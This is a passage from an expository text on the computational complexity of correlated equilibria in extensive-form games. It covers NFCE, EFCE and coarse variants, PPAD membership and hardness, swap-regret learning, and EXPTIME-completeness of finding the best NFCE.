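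The running times matched the theory more closely for large games than for small ones. Within an hour, the method for a TMECom solved games with more than 16,000 endings, while column generation for a TMECor solved games with more than 2,000. On trees up to ten moves deep, the two methods took about the same time, even though finding a TMECom takes polynomial time and finding a TMECor is NP-hard. The nonlinear program for a TME scaled poorly, and its running time varied greatly between games.

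## Does the same obstacle arise when the players have different interests?

Players with different interests can also gain from a shared random draw, as long as each is willing to follow the plan drawn for them. They have as many joint plans as a team would, and an equilibrium is again a probability distribution over those plans. Whether this makes an equilibrium hard to compute depends on when the players receive their advice and on whether they want the best equilibrium or will accept any.

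### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws a joint plan from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by doing something else, given what the mediator told them and assuming the others obey.

For two players, let μ(p, q) be the probability that the mediator draws plan p for player 1 and plan q for player 2, and let u₁ be player 1's payoff. Player 1 is willing to obey if

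Σ μ(p, q) [u₁(p′, q) − u₁(p, q)] ≤ 0, for every plan p and every alternative p′,

where the sum runs over player 2's plans q. Player 2 has similar conditions, which a team does not need.

The conditions are linear in μ, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. To use the same program on a game tree, we would have to list the plans. In two-player Kuhn poker, one player has 27 reduced plans and the other has 64, so the program already has 1,728 unknowns and 4,734 conditions.

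A coarse correlated equilibrium places weaker conditions on the distribution, because the players must decide whether to obey before they hear the advice. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this matters. Two players each secretly choose "quit", "large" or "small". If either quits, both get 2. If both choose the same size, both get 0. If the sizes differ, the player who chose "large" gets 5 and the other gets 1.

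Suppose the mediator tosses a coin to decide who plays "large" and who plays "small". Each player expects 3 from obeying. A player who refuses before hearing the advice can expect 2 by quitting, 2.5 by always choosing "large" or 0.5 by always choosing "small", so both accept. But a player told to play "small" expects only 1 from obeying and would rather quit for 2. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

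### When the advice arrives

In a game tree, the mediator can hand over a whole plan before play or recommend one move at a time. Combining this choice with the two rules about refusing gives four kinds of equilibrium:

| Equilibrium | What the mediator reveals | When a player may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) | the player's whole plan, before play | after seeing the plan |
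| Normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE) | the player's whole plan, before play | only before seeing the plan |
| Extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) | one move, at each information set the player reaches | after seeing the move |
| Extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE) | one move, at each information set the player reaches | at any information set, but before seeing the move |

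When the mediator recommends one move at a time, a player who refuses gets no further advice.

Von Stengel and Forges introduced the EFCE in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* and illustrated it with a job application. An applicant is strong or weak with equal probability. The applicant knows which, and sends either an eager or a generic letter. The company sees only the letter and accepts or rejects the applicant. If it accepts a strong applicant, the applicant gets 4 and the company gets 10. If it accepts a weak one, the applicant gets 6 and the company gets 0. If it rejects either type, the applicant gets 0 and the company gets 6.

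With an EFCE, the mediator can use one of the letters as a password. It picks the password at random and tells the company to accept only applicants who send it. It tells a strong applicant to send the password and a weak applicant to send a letter chosen by a separate coin toss. A weak applicant learns nothing about the password from this advice, so either letter works half the time and the applicant gains nothing by disobeying. The company also has no reason to disobey. An applicant who sends the password is strong with probability 2/3, so accepting earns the company 20/3 on average, which is more than 6. An applicant who sends the other letter is certainly weak. The average payoff is 3.5 for the applicant and 6.5 for the company.

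This fails if the mediator gives out whole plans, because the applicant's plan has an entry for each type, and a weak applicant can copy the letter a strong one would send. In fact, the company never accepts anyone in any NFCE of this game. Both types learn the same thing about the company's plan from the plan the applicant receives, and both want to be accepted, so both send a letter with the best chance of acceptance. The company therefore accepts strong and weak applicants equally often. Accepting then earns it 5 on average, so it would do better to reject everyone. The total payoff in every NFCE is 6, compared with 10 for the EFCE.

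The less a player knows when deciding whether to refuse, the easier it is for the mediator to get the player to obey. Every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE, every NFCE is an EFCE, every EFCE is an EFCCE, and every EFCCE is an NFCCE.

### Any equilibrium or the best one

Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff can be much harder than finding any equilibrium at all, even when everyone has the same interests. When all the players share one payoff and face no adversary, the best joint plan is an equilibrium of every kind, since nobody can gain by abandoning it. Finding that plan is NP-hard in Chu and Halpern's satisfiability game.

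Finding some equilibrium of the same game is easy. We can start with any joint plan and improve one teammate's plan at a time while keeping the other's fixed. The payoff is never more than 1/3, and with m clauses each improvement raises it by at least 1/(3m), so the process stops after at most m improvements. Neither teammate can then gain by changing only their own plan, so the joint plan is an equilibrium, though it may be far from the best one.

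The table shows how hard the two problems are for game trees with perfect recall and chance moves. Here, "finding the best equilibrium" means deciding whether some equilibrium has a total payoff, or another weighted sum of payoffs, that reaches a given threshold.

| Equilibrium | Finding any | Finding the best |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, two players | PPAD-complete | NP-complete |
| NFCE | in PPAD | EXPTIME-complete |
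| EFCE | polynomial | NP-complete |
| EFCCE and NFCCE | polynomial | NP-complete |

### Ellipsoid against hope

*Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2008) shows how to compute a correlated equilibrium when there are too many joint plans to list but each player has only a few plans. For example, a one-shot game with 30 players and two actions each has 60 individual plans and about a billion joint plans.

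Their algorithm builds a correlated equilibrium from a failed attempt to prove that none exists. If there were no correlated equilibrium, linear programming duality would give a nonnegative weight y(p, p′) for every switch by a player from a plan p to another plan p′. For every joint plan, the players' gains from switching away from it, multiplied by these weights, would add up to at least 1. The 30-player game has only 60 weights but about a billion of these conditions, one for each joint plan.

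The ellipsoid method, which does not need a list of all the conditions, searches for such weights. Every game has a correlated equilibrium, so the search is bound to fail, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden called the algorithm "ellipsoid against hope". It handles each candidate set of weights as follows:

1. Treat a player's weights as rates of switching between plans, and find probabilities for the plans at which the flow into each plan equals the flow out of it. Do this for every player.
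2. Let the players randomise independently with these probabilities. Their weighted gains then average exactly zero, because each plan's payoff counts as much for switches into the plan as against switches out of it.
3. Average the conditions on the weights using the same probabilities. The candidate gives this averaged condition a total of 0, not the required 1, so the ellipsoid method can use the condition to rule the candidate out.

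After polynomially many candidates, the remaining ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution, so the averaged conditions collected so far contradict one another. By duality again, some mixture of the independent strategies from step 2 must be a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear program finds it. In 2015, Jiang and Leyton-Brown gave a version that uses a single joint plan at each step instead of independent strategies and returns an exact equilibrium over a short list of joint plans.

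The algorithm needs a quick way to calculate expected payoffs when the players randomise independently, which is easy in a game tree. But it also needs a weight for every pair of a player's plans, and there can be too many pairs to list. In three-player Kuhn poker with twelve ranks, player 1 has about 2.8 × 10^11 reduced plans, and so about 8 × 10^22 pairs.

Huang and von Stengel showed in 2008 that this problem disappears for an EFCE. A player who refuses a recommended move has seen only the advice given up to that point and receives none afterwards. Each weight therefore needs to specify only the refused move and a sequence that the player follows instead. Player 1 has 97 sequences in the twelve-rank game, so fewer than 10,000 weights are enough. Huang and von Stengel find the balancing probabilities one information set at a time, starting from the root. Their algorithm finds an EFCE in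 polynomial time without listing the exponentially many joint plans. An EFCE is also an EFCCE and an NFCCE, so finding either of these coarse equilibria is no harder.

### Approximating an NFCE

In an NFCE, a player who has received a whole plan could react to it in any way, so the same shortcut cannot be used. Until recently, the main progress came from learning algorithms.

The multiplicative weights method described earlier keeps a player's ordinary regret small, and if every player learns this way, their past play approaches an NFCCE. An NFCE requires small swap regret, which compares the player's results with those of a rule such as "whenever you played p, play p′ instead", rather than those of a single fixed plan. The rule may name a different replacement for every plan. The standard method for keeping swap regret small, which Blum and Mansour published in 2007, runs a separate learner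 for each plan, and a player in a game tree has exponentially many plans.

In 2024, Peng and Rubinstein, and separately Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, found methods that avoid this. The methods run several copies of an ordinary learner, each updating at a different speed, and play a mixture of the copies' strategies. A player could gain by swapping a slow copy's plans only if better plans were available while that copy stayed fixed, and a faster copy would already have learned to exploit most of that advantage. The possible gains at successive speeds therefore largely cancel.

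With N plans and a permitted error of ε, the number of rounds needed is roughly (log N)^(1/ε). Since log N is at most polynomial in the size of the tree, the method takes polynomial time for any fixed error. But the exponent grows quickly as the error shrinks. For player 1 in twelve-rank Kuhn poker, log N is about 26, and an error of 0.1 gives a bound of more than 10^14 rounds even without the constants.

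No learning method can do much better in general. In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) note that their earlier result rules out swap-regret guarantees that are polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε. This leaves open whether another kind of algorithm could find an NFCE quickly.

### Finding an exact NFCE

An NFCE always exists, so NP-hardness is the wrong standard for the difficulty of finding one. Researchers instead use PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by an argument about graphs. The graph is huge and made of separate directed lines and loops, and a short program can compute which points come just before and after any given point. Given one point where a line begins, the task is to find another point where a line begins or ends. There must be one because the line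 has to stop somewhere, but it may pass through exponentially many points first.

PPAD contains every search problem that an algorithm can translate into this one in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem. If P equals NP, they all have one, because an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

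In November 2026, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, proved that finding an exact NFCE is in PPAD for any number of players. This was already known for two players, because a Nash equilibrium is an NFCE. With three or more players, the exact Nash equilibria of a game may all need irrational probabilities, so the researchers start from an approximate one:

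1. Find strategies from which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating alone. This is the only step that uses a PPAD search.
2. Rewrite each player's behavioural strategy as a mixture of a few pure plans. If the numbers of actions at a player's information sets, less one for each set, add up to d, then d + 1 plans are enough.
3. Combine the players' mixtures into a distribution over joint plans. Drawing the plans independently could produce exponentially many combinations, so bring in one player at a time and discard superfluous combinations along the way, without changing any player's gain from any deviation.
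4. Keep the remaining joint plans and use a linear program to find new probabilities for them that make the equilibrium exact.

The third step uses the same argument that showed why a team needs only a few joint plans. The final list contains at most 1 + Σ d(d + 1) joint plans, where the sum is over the players. This bound is never more than 1 + N(N − 1) for a tree with N endings. In three-player Kuhn poker with twelve ranks, each player has d = 48, so the list contains at most 7,057 of the roughly 8 × 10^37 reduced joint plans.

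The fourth step works because a list of joint plans that supports an approximate equilibrium with a small enough error must also support an exact one. The error is the largest gain from deviating. For a fixed list, the smallest possible error is the solution of a linear program whose coefficients are fractions with limited denominators, so it is either zero or larger than a bound that the algorithm can calculate in advance. If the approximate equilibrium's error is below that bound, the smallest possible error must be zero.

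An NFCE is therefore no harder to find than a Nash equilibrium, and every game has one that can be written as a short list of joint plans. This doesn't settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find one.

### Hardness with a limit on the list

Cheval and colleagues also prove that finding an NFCE is PPAD-complete, even for two players, if the number of joint plans listed must not exceed a particular limit, such as (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1).

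The proof starts with a one-shot game in which each player has r actions, and embeds it in a game tree. A public coin toss determines whether the players play this game or a matching game, in which each picks one of m labels, one binary digit at a time. Player 1 wins the matching game if the labels agree, and player 2 wins if they differ. In an NFCE, even a player who knows their own complete plan must have no information about which label the other will pick. Every pair of labels must therefore be equally likely, which requires at least m² joint plans.

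With r = 10, the construction uses 8,192 labels. The equilibrium needs at least 67.1 million joint plans, and the limit on the list's length is only 0.2% higher. Independent labels use up almost all the randomness the list can hold, so the players' actions in the original game must be nearly independent too. Those actions form an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard to find.

This argument depends on the limit, because the same games are easy without it. A linear program can find a correlated equilibrium of the original game, and the mediator can combine it with independent, uniformly random labels. The combination uses at most r² times as many joint plans as the labels alone, which is still polynomial. Cheval and colleagues leave open whether finding an NFCE is PPAD-hard without a limit, or with a looser one.

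### Polytope games

Anagnostides and colleagues studied a broader class of games a month earlier. In a polytope game, each player chooses a point in a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, and each player's payoff is linear in their own point when the others' points are fixed. Game trees are a special case in which the points are sequence-form vectors.

The proof uses a function f that moves the points of a many-dimensional cube. A fixed point is a point that f leaves where it is, and finding one is PPAD-hard, even approximately. Suppose player 1 picks a point x and player 2 picks a point y. Player 1 wants x to be close to y, while player 2 wants y to be close to f(x). In a Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point.

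A correlated equilibrium can avoid the fixed point of f. If f rotates a square by 90 degrees about its centre, the mediator can recommend the four corners in turn and never recommend the centre, which is the fixed point. In general, each point recommended to player 1 only has to be an average of the points that f maps the recommended points to. Anagnostides and colleagues call a set of points with this property a fixed set.

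The researchers rule out this possibility by running several slowed-down copies of f at once, each moving a point only part of the way to f(x). A single list of recommendations, with the same pattern of averaging, has to work for all the copies. If the list is short, the points for at least one copy must lie so close together that one of them is nearly a fixed point of f. They then turn this game into a polytope game by replacing the squared distances in the payoffs with linear terms and extra constraints.

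They conclude that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium of a polytope game is PPAD-hard for any polynomial limit on the number of joint strategies in the list, if the permitted error is exponentially small. The problem is hard only when both conditions hold. If a larger error ε is acceptable, we can start from any point and apply f repeatedly, and roughly the first 1/ε points form an approximate fixed set.

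A second part of the theorem allows much larger errors, which shrink only polynomially as the game grows. Anagnostides and colleagues made this part conditional on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed in 2016. It concerns circuits with loops, whose gates carry numbers between 0 and 1. Finding values that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-hard, and the conjecture states that this remains true when some fixed fraction of the gates may fail. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI preprint reports a proof with a translation that lengthens the input only slightly more than proportionally. If that proof is correct, the second part no longer depends on a conjecture, since it needs only a weaker result. Anagnostides and colleagues keep the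 condition until human experts have verified the proof.

Neither part applies directly to an NFCE in a game tree. The polytopes in the proof need a different kind of constraint from the sequence form's flow constraints, so the hard games are not game trees.

An NFCE can sometimes be found efficiently even when there are exponentially many plans. In a Markov game, the players repeatedly see the state of a system and act at the same time, and their actions affect the next state. A plan specifies an action for every state, so the number of plans is exponential. Anagnostides and colleagues nevertheless give an efficient method for finding an NFCE in these games when the number of rounds is finite and the number of players is fixed. With many players, *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) proves that the problem can be PPAD-hard.

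### Finding the best EFCE

Cheval and colleagues showed in 2025 that finding the best equilibrium is NP-complete for an EFCE and the two coarse versions, with any number of players. Von Stengel and Forges had already proved that it is NP-hard for an EFCE. The new result was that a short proof exists whenever the answer is yes.

That proof is a list of joint plans with their probabilities. To check an EFCE, we need only the probability that the joint plan leads to each ending when everyone obeys and, for each recommended move that a player might refuse, the probabilities that the others' plans allow each ending the player could then reach. There are polynomially many of these numbers, so by the same argument that limited a team's list of joint plans, any EFCE has an equivalent one that uses only polynomially many joint plans.

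In two-player games without chance moves, and in triangle-free games, the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) can be computed in polynomial time. In these games, the consistency constraints describe the set of correlation plans exactly, and a linear program can combine them with the conditions for obedience. Finding the best normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) is NP-hard even in two-player games without chance moves.

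For other games, Brian Zhang and colleagues developed the correlation DAG in a 2022 paper that also introduced two-sided column generation. The correlation DAG extends the team belief DAG by treating the mediator as a coordinator for all the players.

The correlation DAG must also represent what would happen if a player refused, because the linear program needs constraints ensuring that no player gains by refusing. For an NFCCE, a player can refuse only at the start, so this adds little, and the graph's size has a bound similar to the one for teams. For an EFCCE or EFCE, a player could refuse at any of their information sets. The others would not know and would continue to follow their advice, so the graph must include many more combinations. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no method can match the NFCCE's bound for EFCCE or EFCE.

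### Why the best NFCE can need exponentially many plans

The short proof for an EFCE has no counterpart for an NFCE, because a player's reason to disobey may depend on any detail of the whole plan. Cheval and colleagues use this to build small game trees whose best NFCE needs exponentially many joint plans.

Their game tests whether a logical formula with variables x₁ to xₙ is true for every assignment. As in the earlier game between two independent teams, the formula is true if at least one of its terms holds. One player gives values to the variables, another chooses a term, and each variable also has its own checker. Chance picks one of the following tests:

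- In a formula test, the first player gives the value of one variable and the second names a term. They succeed if the term does not require the opposite value.
- In a memory test, the checker for a variable has to name the value of an earlier variable.
- In a betting test, the checker for a variable can pass and get 0, or guess the variable's value, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The test succeeds only if the checker passes.

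The mediator wants every test to succeed. For the memory tests, the plan for the checker of xᵢ must include the values of all the earlier variables. In an NFCE, the checker reads this plan before play and could use those values in the betting test. The checker will pass rather than bet only if xᵢ is equally likely to be true or false, whatever the earlier values are. This holds for every variable, so all 2ⁿ assignments must be equally likely. The second player doesn't know which variable a formula test will use, so the recommended term must agree with the whole assignment. The mediator can therefore make every test succeed only if the formula is true for all 2ⁿ assignments.

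For the formula "x₁ or not x₁" with 29 further variables that play no part in it, the tree has about 3,500 nodes. Its best NFCE needs more than a billion joint plans, while its best EFCE needs only two. In the EFCE, the checker has not seen the advice for the memory tests when it faces a betting test, so the mediator can use one coin toss to make every variable true or every variable false.

A small change, removing the betting test for the variables that the mediator chooses, makes the problem PSPACE-hard. In the formula "for every x₁, there is an x₂ that equals x₁", the mediator chooses x₂, so it can toss a coin for x₁ and copy the result to x₂. In the formula "there is an x₂ that equals x₁ for every x₁", x₂ comes first, so the checker for x₁ knows the value of x₂. The mediator must then make x₁ random given x₂, and the two will differ half the time. Formulas that alternate many times between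 "for every" and "there is" work the same way, and deciding whether they are true is PSPACE-complete.

The proof needs chance moves and a number of players that grows with the formula. Cheval and colleagues had also claimed the result for games without chance moves, but withdrew that claim after finding a gap in the argument.

For games with the same kind of input, finding the best Nash equilibrium is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is in PSPACE, so the best NFCE is at least as hard to find as the best Nash equilibrium. In one-shot games the order is reversed, because the best correlated equilibrium can be found in polynomial time.

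### A result without unproved assumptions

Hardness results usually depend on an assumption such as P ≠ NP, which could turn out to be false. Deng and colleagues cite recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude with claimed refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, based on algorithms for 3-SAT that reduce the exponent in the running time by a polylogarithmic factor. The earlier argument that methods for team games must take time exponential in the information complexity k relied on this hypothesis. If the algorithms are correct, that argument does not rule out savings of that size.

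For the best NFCE, no such assumption is needed. Florian Horn proved in 2026 that the problem is EXPTIME-complete in game trees with chance moves, a result that Cheval and colleagues describe as strengthening their own. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The best NFCE belongs to it because we can list all the joint plans and solve the resulting linear program, and Horn's result shows that it is as hard as any problem in the class. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the best NFCE has none either, even if P equals NP.

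A long list of joint plans can have a short description. The best NFCE for "x₁ or not x₁" uses a billion joint plans, but it can be described as tossing a fair coin for each variable. Horn's result is stronger than showing that the list is long, because it means that no such shorthand can let an algorithm decide in polynomial time, for every game, how good the best NFCE is.
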